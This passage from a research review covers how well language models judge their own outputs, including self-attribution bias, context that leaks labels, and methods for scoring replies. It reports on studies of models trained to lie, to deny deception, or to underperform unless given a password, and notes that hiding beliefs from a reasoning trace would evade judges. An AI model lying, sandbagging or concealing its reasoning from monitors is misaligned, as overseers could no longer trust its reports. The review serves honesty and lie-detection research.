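Accuracy here is how often the model reaches the correct final answer despite the error. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that do not reason before answering. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots, with some exceptions. On simple errors, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% when it was in its own turn, a blind spot of 1 − 46.2/90.6 = 49%. On realistic mathematical solutions, its blind spot was only 0.5%.

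The models often had the knowledge they needed. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the usual training examples for chat models, which almost never show an assistant correcting itself partway through a reply. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that include corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

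Tsui also looked for the effect in the activations of two small models. The average difference in activations between the two conditions gave a direction that represents the conversational role. Subtracting this direction while a model processed the error in its own turn made the model correct the error more often, while a random change of the same size generally did not.

These results support an effect of the text's role even when the model did not write the errors. Tsui makes no claim about authorship, and notes that the text's role and its position in the conversation always changed together. The task also differs from self-evaluation because the model is not asked whether the answer is right and has to detect the error while continuing the same reply.

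The effect on models' real mistakes may be much smaller than 64.5%. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors. They had the knowledge to catch at least this share, and possibly more, since a model may miss an error in the user's message for reasons other than a lack of knowledge.

The blind spot also differs from self-attribution bias in two ways. It appears with inserted errors, while the bias in code ratings was weak for inserted patches. The blind spot also nearly disappears in most reasoning models, but self-attribution bias persisted in the reasoning models tested for it. Role may contribute to both effects, but it doesn't explain why models would be more lenient towards patches they wrote than towards inserted ones.

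Wang and colleagues changed the role in which the model judges. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems only as well as a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. After the model gave a solution without the password, they had it write the next user message. The simulated user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions but also to 40% of the correct ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.685. The model could therefore criticise a solution in the assistant's turn when it wrote as the user. We can't tell how much the change of role helped, because there is no result for an ordinary follow-up question on the same solutions.

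A model that has been playing a character may also stay in character when it answers a follow-up question, because the role-play is still going on. Quoting the transcript instead lets the model judge the role-play from outside.

### Commitment and stated authorship

Khullar and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a model may commit to an answer by producing it and then judge it favourably, much as people tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Their multiple-choice tests fit this hypothesis. The models rated every option, chose one and rated them all again, and they gave extra weight to the option they had chosen. Merely seeing an answer filled in could raise its rating, so the researchers also tried filling in the other options. They included 1,000 questions with no right answer, for which better knowledge could not justify a higher rating.

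Commitment to earlier words can also make a model abandon its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against their answers. On average, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed an argument to the model's own earlier output than when the same argument had no stated author. The study suggests that a model may defer to the argument to stay consistent with its own supposed earlier reasoning.

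This result and those of Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, conflict with the claim that stating authorship has little effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences. Since the models wrote none of the sentences, a judge could not recognise its own writing style. The same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. On average, a set scored between 0.29 and 0.57 points higher with the label "your own selection" than with "another language model". The labels had this effect whether or not they were true.

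The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The shift of 0.29 to 0.57 points that Chae and colleagues found on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 5% to 10% of the range, and the 0.5 points that Khullar and colleagues treat as small is 5% of a range from 0 to 10. Chae and colleagues also asked for judgments of taste, where a judge has little information besides the label, while Khullar and colleagues used patches with a definite security flaw. Stated authorship may well have a modest effect that grows when quality is hard to judge. Implied authorship had a clearly larger effect in the code-risk experiments.

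*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign that models resist corrections to their own work, as they should if they defended it in general. The study paired drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as a request to write in capital letters, with edits that a checking program had confirmed as fixes. The model that wrote each draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the original conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new context.

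Across 85 drafts and four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, while the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the study did not find that writers rejected good edits more often. In 38 of the 39 cases where writers rejected an edit, they named a flaw in it rather than a preference for their own version.

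This evidence has the same weakness as the AUROC comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, because the judge and its relation to the text changed together. The writers in all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits, while the outside judges rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Some of the outside judges were probably just stricter. Guey and Bougault also caution that the sample is too small to rule out effects below about 13 points, and that more advanced models may behave differently.

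Scoring a draft and judging an edit are also different tasks. A model can overrate its draft and still accept an edit, since the edit only has to improve the draft. A proposed edit also draws attention to a specific part of the text, which may help the model see the fault. A developer could therefore ask the model to consider a concrete change instead of giving an overall score, although no study covered here has compared the two requests on the same outputs.

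### Recognition and self-preference

Khullar and colleagues take the difference between on-policy and off-policy results as a sign that models recognise their own answers in some way. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking models whether they had written a given text, or which of two texts was theirs. Models were generally less accurate when the texts were in assistant turns than in a user's message.

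In the test most like a follow-up question, the model is shown one text in an assistant turn and asked whether it wrote that text. When the other texts came from models of similar strength, estimated accuracy was within 0.05 of chance for every model in the analysis. If explicit recognition caused self-attribution bias, it should work better in the position where the bias appears. The models also tended to claim texts they judged better, so some of their apparent recognition came from rating quality.

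Recognition can still influence judgement. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to identify their own writing, and the training also made the models prefer it. In paired comparisons, the rate at which a model chose its own text as better rose by a median of 0.25. A model may also favour its own text because the wording is familiar, even if it cannot say that it wrote it, since its own wording is by nature wording that it finds probable.

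Self-preference is a model's tendency to prefer its own text over another's. Researchers measure it by comparing ratings of different texts, so a model may favour its own text simply because that text is better. To measure self-attribution bias, they compare ratings of the same text in two formats. In the experiment with story elements, Chae and colleagues found that self-preference without labels disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

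A judge can prefer even its own wrong answers without being biased toward itself. If it could not solve a question, it may also struggle to compare answers to it, and sometimes pick its own by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. They count as bias only the judge's preference for its own answer beyond its preference for the replacement.

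On the AlpacaEval set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave comparable answers by other models. For Gemma-2-9B, the average was 43.5% and the difference was 22.9 points, so the control did not remove the bias in every case.

Overall, 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, these examples cover 89.6% of the measured preference, but according to its introduction, an average of 89.6% of that preference is due to the judge's uncertainty. The large reductions for many individual models fit the introduction better.

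These findings do not undermine the basic comparison in the self-attribution study, where the same model rates the same patch in two formats, but they suggest another reason why the bias might be stronger on-policy. GPT-5's failing patches are for issues it could not solve, so it may be unsure about any patch for those issues and more easily swayed by the format. A researcher could test this by having GPT-5 rate other models' failing patches for the same issues in both the quoted-transcript and follow-up formats. If those ratings rose as much as the ratings of its own failing patches, the difficulty of the issues would explain the bias better than authorship does. Khullar and colleagues' cross-model ratings come close to this test, but they average over correct and incorrect patches.

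## What else the model sees when it judges

The judge's context usually contains more than a question and an output. It may include the original system prompt or the reasoning the model wrote before it answered, and researchers often add other samples, solved examples or a request for honesty. Any of these can supply evidence needed for the judgment, but some can also give away the label, in which case a higher score doesn't mean that the model is better at judging its own output.

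### Context that gives away the label

The UK AI Security Institute's test set Varied Deception shows how this can happen. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answered each question twice, once under a system prompt that encourages honesty and once under one that induces a lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Because all the lies come with one kind of system prompt and all the honest answers with the other, a judge that saw the system prompt could reach an AUROC of 1 without reading the answers.

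Cooney and colleagues avoided this by removing the system prompt from the transcript before showing it to their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro. This judge is a separate model, but a model judging its own answers would need the same precaution.

Another solution is to use the same context for lies and truths. In the setting where Wang and colleagues imply that the user means harm, each multiple-choice question appears once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, so the context carries no information about the label. The drawback is that the model had chosen the wrong answer to every question, so the right answers are text that the researchers inserted. For their password-locked model, which solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password, they instead sampled eight solutions to each problem and kept one right and one wrong, so the model wrote both.

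A researcher can check for a leak by deleting the output from every item and asking the judge to score the remaining context. In the multiple-choice setting, each context occurs once with a lie and once with a truth, so a judge that gives identical inputs identical scores gets an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on another test set means the context alone reveals some of the labels.

### Instructions that stay in force

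In the follow-up format, the original system prompt normally still applies when the model answers the question about its output. If that prompt instructs the model to lie, the model may lie again. In the quoted-transcript format, the researcher can include the system prompt in the quoted text or leave it out.

| Original system prompt | Evidence it gives the judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
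| In force | The instruction and the motive | The judge may obey it, or take the label from it |
| Quoted | The instruction and the motive | The judge may take the label from it |
| Left out | None | The judge may mistake a lie for an honest error |

Half of the lie-inducing prompts in Varied Deception also tell the model to maintain its lie if challenged, for example by denying any deception. Cooney and colleagues added this to make the test harder for detectors that rely on follow-up questions, but they do not report results separately for the two halves. One of their four detectors is the outside judge and the other three are classifiers fitted to activations or answer probabilities, so none uses the model's own yes or no as the verdict. The published results therefore do not show how much an instruction to keep lying reduces the accuracy of simply asking the model "Did you lie?", though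 the data could be used to measure this.

The split could matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose a model never confesses after an honest answer, admits 90% of its lies when it has no instruction to maintain them, and admits 10% when it does. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95 on the half without the instruction and 0.55 on the half with it, which gives 0.75 overall. Judged by the overall figure, the model would look mediocre, although it can recognise its lies and is obeying its system prompt.

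To train their "Did-You-Lie" probe, Cooney and colleagues told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. Because the training lies include both confessions and denials, the probe cannot simply learn to detect whether the model answers yes or no. A self-evaluation prompt that takes the yes or no at face value lacks this protection.

A denial can also be sincere. Cooney and colleagues note that some role-play prompts may lead the model to adopt the false belief. If it still holds that belief when questioned, "no" is an honest answer, and the item's label is wrong.

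Training can make a model keep following an instruction that is no longer in its prompt. To build their model organisms, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the behaviour, then removed the prompt and trained the model on the resulting conversations. Changing the context of the judgement cannot remove an instruction learned this way.

Even so, a model trained to give false answers may judge them well. The password-locked model reached an AUROC of 0.87 when it judged its own quoted solutions with no password in the prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that they trained their models to lie in particular situations, but not to defend those lies in other contexts. A model trained to do both might judge itself much less accurately.

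### The reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the trace can contain an explicit statement of a belief that the answer denies. When asked whether it believes the user is male or female, one of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms writes in its trace that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

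Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the trace in three settings. In MASK, a system prompt assigns the model a role that gives it a reason to lie. In Secret Side Constraint, the model follows an encrypted instruction and denies doing so. Password Lock uses the password-locked model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the transcripts, with these AUROCs:

| Setting | Without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|
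| MASK | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Secret Side Constraint | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Password Lock | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The average gain is only about 0.02, and MASK left little room for improvement. The comparison may also reflect more than the trace, because the models normally answered with reasoning switched off and the post doesn't say whether the scores with and without a trace come from the same answers. In the last two settings, the judge was apparently the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, while a specially trained version had written the answers. This mismatch may matter more than the trace, since the password-locked model scored 0.87 on its own quoted solutions and the judge here scored 0.64. But the two tests may have used different solutions, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the advantage of judging one's own work.

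The trace seems to matter much more in Varied Deception. The outside judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, which do not write reasoning traces, and 0.74 to 0.99 on all the other models. General ability doesn't explain the gap well. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-4B have the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, but the judge reached 0.53 on Llama and 0.85 on Qwen. The models differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than judging the same answers with and without the trace.

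The two judges also answered different questions. Wang and colleagues asked theirs whether a statement was inaccurate, which a judge can often decide from its own knowledge. Cooney and colleagues asked theirs whether the model had contradicted its own belief, and counted an answer as a lie only if the judge's confidence was at least 8 out of 10. Without a system prompt or a trace, a false answer to a trivia question looks much like a mistake, so the judge could have identified the answer as false without having good reason to be that confident it was a lie.

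A reasoning trace can also reveal the system prompt to the judge after the prompt itself has been removed, for example if the model writes "I have been told to give a wrong answer." The system prompts that Cooney and colleagues used to build their model organisms include an instruction not to mention them, even in the reasoning, which reduces this risk.

Those model organisms give a judge that reads traces another advantage. To check that the models held the hidden beliefs, the researchers looked for signs of them in the reasoning and removed conversations without a clear sign. This check favours beliefs that a reader of the trace can see. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the judge's strong results on these models. A model that also kept its beliefs out of its reasoning would be harder to catch, and they did not test models instructed to do this.

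When a model judges whether an answer is correct, the reasoning may lead it to accept a wrong conclusion. Kadavath and colleagues found a related effect in a classifier they trained to predict whether a model could solve a problem. They added hints to mathematics problems, including chains of reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The classifier gave lower scores with these bad hints than with good ones, but the bad hints still partly misled it.

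### Other samples of the same answer

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the disagreement is a sign that it is unsure. Kadavath and colleagues used this in 2022 by showing the model five of its own samples, including the answer to be judged. If the question asks for the third president of the United States, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then has to say whether "James Monroe" is correct.

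This improved self-evaluation on all the short-answer tasks. Kadavath and colleagues summarised the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The score depends on both ranking and calibration, so an improvement in it does not show how much the ranking of answers improved.

The extra samples helped less with programming and with written solutions to mathematics problems, possibly because short answers are easy to compare, while two correct programs may have almost no lines in common.

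The model may be doing little more than counting how many samples match the proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues' fixed prompt includes six solved examples, each with a list of five samples. The proposed answer is true in the three examples where it appears three times in the list, and false in the three where it appears once. A model could therefore learn from these examples to approve the most common answer. A researcher can check whether the model adds anything by comparing its judgement with a count of the matching samples.

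Counting fails when the model repeats a mistake, because the wrong answer then looks well supported. It also fails to catch lies if every sample comes from a conversation with the same instruction to lie.

Samples drawn without that instruction would be much more informative, but they come close to giving the judge the label. Cooney et al. and Wang et al. both used answers from a neutral context to establish what the model knew. A judge that sees such an answer next to the suspect one only has to notice that they differ. This may help detect lies in practice, but it tests consistency between answers, not what the model can tell from its output alone.

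### Worked examples and requests for honesty

Worked examples in a prompt show the model how to use the scale and the answer format. In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, adding more examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Better calibration can still help someone who approves every answer with a P(True) above 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tried to encourage honesty with a prompt containing 128 examples, and the average AUROC for lie detection stayed at 0.82. Worked examples might still help with judging, because none of these showed a model scoring a transcript for inaccuracies. In each one, a user asked a model with some system prompt whether it had deceptive goals, and the model replied. The average could also have stayed the same because gains in some settings offset losses in others.

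The same 128 examples were the best of the prompts tested for making models answer honestly, so the same context evidently affects honest answering and accurate judging differently. Wang and colleagues also tried shorter prompts, such as a system prompt that describes the assistant as completely honest. Some of these gave small further gains in lie detection. Adding such a prompt to a model already trained on examples of honesty raised its share of honest answers from 52% to 65%.

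If the model sees a request for honesty before answering, it may tell fewer lies, and the lies that remain may be easier or harder to detect. The AUROCs with and without the request then come from different sets of outputs. To measure how the request affects judgement, the researcher should add it only after the outputs are fixed.

Pressing a model to be honest may also lead it to confess to things it hasn't done. Some models do this even without being pressed. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours that none of them had been trained to show. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 7 or 8 questions per behaviour, while two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters did so on at most one. Any test of an honesty instruction therefore needs enough truthful outputs to measure false confessions.

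### The earlier answer, shown or hidden

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) provides a more controlled test of context by having models predict their own behaviour. In one task, the model sees a prompt and an edited version, and predicts whether the edit would change its answer. In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The edit adds a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one less than the calculation gives. GPT-5.5 predicted that its answer would stay the same, but the answer changed to 622 in nine of ten trials.

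The templates for this task come in two versions that differ only in whether they show the model's answer to the original prompt. In another task, the model estimates how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and the prompt normally includes the reference answer. Zeng and colleagues changed what these prompts reveal and, separately, paraphrased the questions. The scores below are averages over six models, with 100 examples for each:

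| Task | Default | Different information | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the edit change your answer? | 0.756 (earlier answer shown at random) | 0.764 (always shown) | 0.771 |
| How likely are you to be right? | 0.789 (reference answer shown) | 0.759 (hidden) | 0.775 |

Always showing the earlier answer improved the first score by 0.008, or about five of the 600 predictions. The default already showed it some of the time, so the difference between always and never showing it could be larger. The paraphrase gave the model no new information but raised the score by 0.015. The earlier answer may help so little because a model can often work it out again. In the weight problem, GPT-5.5 correctly expected to answer 623 to the original prompt but mispredicted how it would respond to the note.

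Hiding the reference answer lowered the second score by 0.030. This effect is larger than it looks because the score is one minus the squared error of the estimate, so a model that always estimated 50% would get at least 0.75.

The estimates could be far off even when the prompt included the reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer to one question in all five samples, yet estimated a 60% chance of being right. It still scored 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 on that question.

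These tasks are about what a model would do, not whether something it wrote is true, so the effects may differ in size in self-evaluation. A reference answer would probably matter much more there, since the model could compare the output with it.

### Reporting what the judge saw

Published descriptions of the context vary in how complete they are. Here is what three of the prompts discussed above contained:

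| | Wang and colleagues, main prompt | Cooney and colleagues, outside judge | Kadavath and colleagues, prompt with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system prompt | Not stated | Removed | None |
| Reasoning trace | Only in a separate test | Included if the model wrote one | Only as part of the answer |
| Other samples | None | None | Four, plus the one judged |
| Worked examples | None | None | Six, or twenty in another version |

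The gap in the first column matters most for MASK, where the system prompt pressures the model to lie. If the judge saw that prompt, some of its AUROC of 0.95 could come from seeing the motive to lie.

Papers would avoid such gaps by printing the judge's complete input, verbatim, for one lie and one truth. They should also state whether each part of the context was in force, quoted or left out, and whether it differed between lies and truths. If any part differed, they should also report the AUROC with the outputs deleted.

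## How a score is read from the reply

A researcher has to turn the model's reply into a score, and different ways of doing this can give different results for the same reply. Suppose the question is "Did the assistant lie?" and the model's next word is "No" with probability 0.50, "Yes" with probability 0.30, and something else, such as "The", with probability 0.20. If the researcher takes the most likely word, the result is "No". The researcher could instead divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which gives a score of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. That may be higher than the score of most other statements in the test.

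### Four read-outs

The normalised probability compares the two permitted answers and ignores everything else:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

In the example, this is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. The read-out needs only one short request and gives a fine-grained score, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It is also unreliable if the model tends to begin its reply with something other than "Yes" or "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.003 and "No" 0.001, the score is 0.75, although the model would almost never start with either word. Kadavath and colleagues gave each answer a letter, so that a single token stands for it. Without the letters, an answer's probability can be split between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

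Training a model as a chat assistant can make these probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback was badly calibrated, and that a single temperature setting of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. With two options, a temperature T divides the log-odds ℓ:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ/T)), where ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

At T = 2.5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.14. The correction makes the probabilities more realistic. Because the scores keep their order and stay on the same side of 0.5, it does not change the AUROC or the balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

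A model can also write a number, for instance from 1 to 100. This works without access to probabilities, but many outputs may get the same number. If probabilities are available, the researcher can break these ties by weighting each possible number k by its probability:

expected score = Σ k × P(k)

Suppose the model would give one statement a score of 70 with probability 0.6 and 90 with probability 0.4. It would give a second statement 70 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 70 for both, but the expected scores are 78 and 50.

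*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on texts that the judges had not written. In one test, a judge rated two replies to the same request separately. It earned a point for giving the higher rating to the reply that people preferred and half a point for a tie, as in AUROC. When the judges gave no reasoning, using the expected score instead of the most likely one raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

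A finer scale did not reliably prevent ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied for 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale, while Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%. On the pairs that GPT-4o tied on the 9-point scale, the expected score identified the better reply 72% of the time, so the judge's probabilities contained information that the written number did not.

If only text is available, the researcher can ask the same question n times and use the share of replies that say "yes":

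score = (number of "yes" replies) / n

The share of "yes" replies estimates the normalised probability if the model answers directly and samples at its ordinary temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the replies are normally identical, so the share is either 0 or 1. Small samples also produce ties. With ten replies, an output with a 2% chance of "yes" gets no "yes" 82% of the time, and one with a 10% chance gets none 35% of the time. Ten replies will often fail to separate two such outputs, which could matter when most outputs score close to zero.

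The fourth read-out lets the model reason in writing before it gives a verdict. A bare verdict is the coarsest score because it has only two values. Its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, since every pair with the same verdict counts as a tie. In the earlier example with four lies and four truths, keeping only the verdicts at a threshold of 50 lowers the AUROC from 15/16 to 12/16, although the model's underlying scores haven't changed. A difference in AUROC between a prompt that returns a verdict and one that returns a number may therefore reflect the read-out more than the wording.

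Adding a confidence rating to the verdict gives a finer score, but the rating needs a sign. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies confidence by +1 for one verdict and −1 for the other. If the model were asked whether a statement is a lie, "yes, 20" would become +20 and "no, 90" would become −90. Without the sign, "no, 90" would rank as more likely to be a lie than "yes, 20". The same study uses the unsigned rating to test whether the model is more confident when its verdict is correct. A paper that reports an AUROC for "confidence" should state whether it used the signed or unsigned rating.

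When a judge writes out its reasoning first, using the probabilities of its final verdict may not help, because the reasoning has often settled the answer by then. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how widely each judge spread its probability over the possible ratings. When GPT-4o rated single replies, the standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. With expected scores, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. These were older models that wrote a brief explanation, so the result may not apply to current reasoning models. Some of the smaller judges did need the explanation when choosing directly between two replies.

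One remedy is to sample several pieces of reasoning and average the probabilities that follow them:

score = (1/m) × Σ P(yes | reasoning j), for j = 1 to m

This recovers some of the uncertainty that a single line of reasoning hides, at the cost of m longer replies.

### Option order, unparsed replies and refusals

With lettered options, a model may favour the first one regardless of its content. Suppose this adds b to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. If "True" is always option (A), every score shifts by b and the ranking stays the same. If the researcher shuffles the options from item to item, some scores rise and others fall, which distorts the ranking. Asking about each item in both orders and averaging the scores removes the bias, because the average of ℓ + b and ℓ − b is ℓ, the log-odds of "True" without the bias. Wang, Zhang and Choi use the same approach when a judge compares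 two texts.

The content of an option can also introduce bias. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the answers in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy fell considerably, and even their largest model chose that option too rarely. A self-evaluation prompt that offers "cannot tell" as a third option could have the same problem.

Some replies fit none of the options. Cooney and colleagues asked a model organism whether avoiding harm was part of its objectives, and could not read its reply as either yes or no. A model may also refuse to answer. None of the studies covered here reports how often models refuse self-evaluation questions, but the way a researcher counts such replies can matter a great deal. Take this invented test:

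| | "Yes, it lied" | "No" | Refusal or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 truths | 10 | 85 | 5 |

If the researcher drops the refusals in the last column, balanced accuracy is (60/70 + 85/95) / 2 = 0.88. If the researcher counts them as "no", it is (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75. The first figure covers only the cases where the model answers, while the second describes a system that lets an output through unless the model flags it as a lie. In this example, refusals are six times as common after lies, so a third rule that treats them as a warning would also give 0.88. A paper should therefore state its rule and report refusals separately for lies and truths.

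### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Rewording a prompt can change the form of the reply as well as its content, and a rigid scoring method may then record a change of form as a change in accuracy. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ordinary question answering. Seven models answered the same questions under 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. For multiple-choice questions, one scoring method picked the option with the highest probability, and the other had a second model compare the full reply with the correct answer.

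On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompts under the first method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the second, its mean accuracy was 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Most of the apparent variation between prompts therefore came from the scoring method. The second method also made the rankings of four open-weight models more consistent, raising the average correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

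A program can score answers as reliably as a second model acting as judge if it handles different forms of the same answer. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The models' rankings were about as stable with this program as with the judge model.

Individual answers can still change between templates when the average is stable, as long as about as many become wrong as become right. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions from each of several sets under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions had the same result every time, right or wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did, so the template affected whether the answer was right for almost half of the questions. A stable average is therefore not enough for a developer who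 needs a reliable judgement of one particular output.

Hua and colleagues did not ask models to judge their own answers, so their results do not show how much of the prompt sensitivity in self-evaluation is due to scoring. The results are still a reason to check the read-out before blaming the wording, especially if the read-out assumes that the reply starts with a particular word or letter.

### Shifted scores and lost ranking

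In the eight-statement example, halving every score lowered the balanced accuracy at a threshold of 50 but left the AUROC unchanged. The table compares a prompt that has this effect with one that lowers only the lies' scores, by 22 points.

| | Scores of lies | Scores of truths | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at 50 | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80, 70, 60, 40 | 55, 30, 20, 10 | 15/16 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
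| All scores halved | 40, 35, 30, 20 | 27.5, 15, 10, 5 | 15/16 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Only lies lowered | 58, 48, 38, 18 | 55, 30, 20, 10 | 11/16 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Both new prompts look useless at a threshold of 50. For the prompt that halved the scores, lowering the threshold to 25 restores balanced accuracy to 0.75, and a threshold of 29 raises it to 0.875. No threshold can do this for the prompt that lowered only the lies' scores, because some lies now score below truths they used to exceed.

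Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, separates these two effects even when the model gives only verdicts. Let H be the share of lies flagged and F the share of truths flagged, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well the judge separates lies from truths, and c (the criterion) measures how biased it is against answering "lie". Suppose the judge flags 84% of lies and 16% of truths with one prompt, and 50% and 2.3% with another. Balanced accuracy drops from 0.84 to 0.74, but d′ is about 2.0 with both prompts, and only c changes, from 0 to 1.

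Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures to study how 13 models refuse unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt, such as prompts that prioritise refusal or direct answers. After accounting for other factors, the type of prompt explained 28.6% of the remaining variation in the criterion, but only 8.0% of that in d′. All 13 models refused more readily with a prompt that prioritised refusal than with one that prioritised answering. Refusing a request is a different task from judging one's own output, but a prompt that stresses honesty or caution might similarly make a model flag more outputs without improving its discrimination.

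The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence for lies and for truths follows two normal curves of equal width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends also fitting a version with unequal widths. d′ can also mislead when rates are extreme. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, models had to tell items they had imagined from items they had been shown, and they recognised almost all of the imagined ones. Differences in d′ therefore mostly reflected how rarely a model called a shown item imagined, so a cautious model could seem better at telling the two apart than it was. If graded scores are available, AUROC can be used without assuming normal curves or equal widths.

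*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) illustrates both problems in models that judged their own writing. In a pilot study, four commercial models read German chat messages, decided whether a person or an AI had written each one, and rated their confidence. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages. Across five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Even if Opus had never misjudged a human message, its balanced accuracy on its own messages could not have exceeded 0.57.

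Yet the confidence ratings of Opus 4.6 ranked the AI messages above the human ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Its low detection rate was therefore largely due to the threshold, and a lower threshold could have raised it. The prompt also affected the ranking, since AUROC does not depend on the threshold and still varied by 0.21. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUROC of only 0.20 to 0.34, so it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Reversing its scores would give 0.66 to 0.80, but the researcher would need labelled data to know to reverse them.

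When two prompts give different balanced accuracies, the researcher can find the cause by comparing their AUROCs on the same outputs and choosing a separate threshold for each prompt on the development set. If the AUROCs are about the same and the new thresholds close the gap, the prompt only shifted the scores. If one AUROC is clearly lower, the researcher can then check for ties and unparsed replies. If that AUROC is still lower with a finer read-out and a sensible rule for unparsed replies, the model discriminates less well under that prompt.

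Ties need particular attention because a shift in scores can cause them at the end of a scale. Suppose a model rates a wrong patch 7 out of 10 and a correct one 9. If a new format would add three points to each, both are capped at 10 and the ranking is lost. This could explain some of the fall in AUROC that Khullar and colleagues found for code ratings.

### Follow-up questions with a trained read-out

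The model's answer can also leave out information in its activations. In Laubrock's main experiments, activation probes on open-weight models separated human from AI texts well, while the models' answers did not and often ranked them the wrong way round. A new threshold cannot recover the missing information, but a classifier trained on the activations might. Several lie detectors therefore ask the model a question after its statement and train a classifier on how the model responds.

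Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built an early version that needs no access to activations. After a statement, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, which did not depend on what the statement was about. Half of the questions concerned lying. The others were factual or had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They asked each question separately, returning the conversation to the original statement each time. A logistic classifier then combined the answers:

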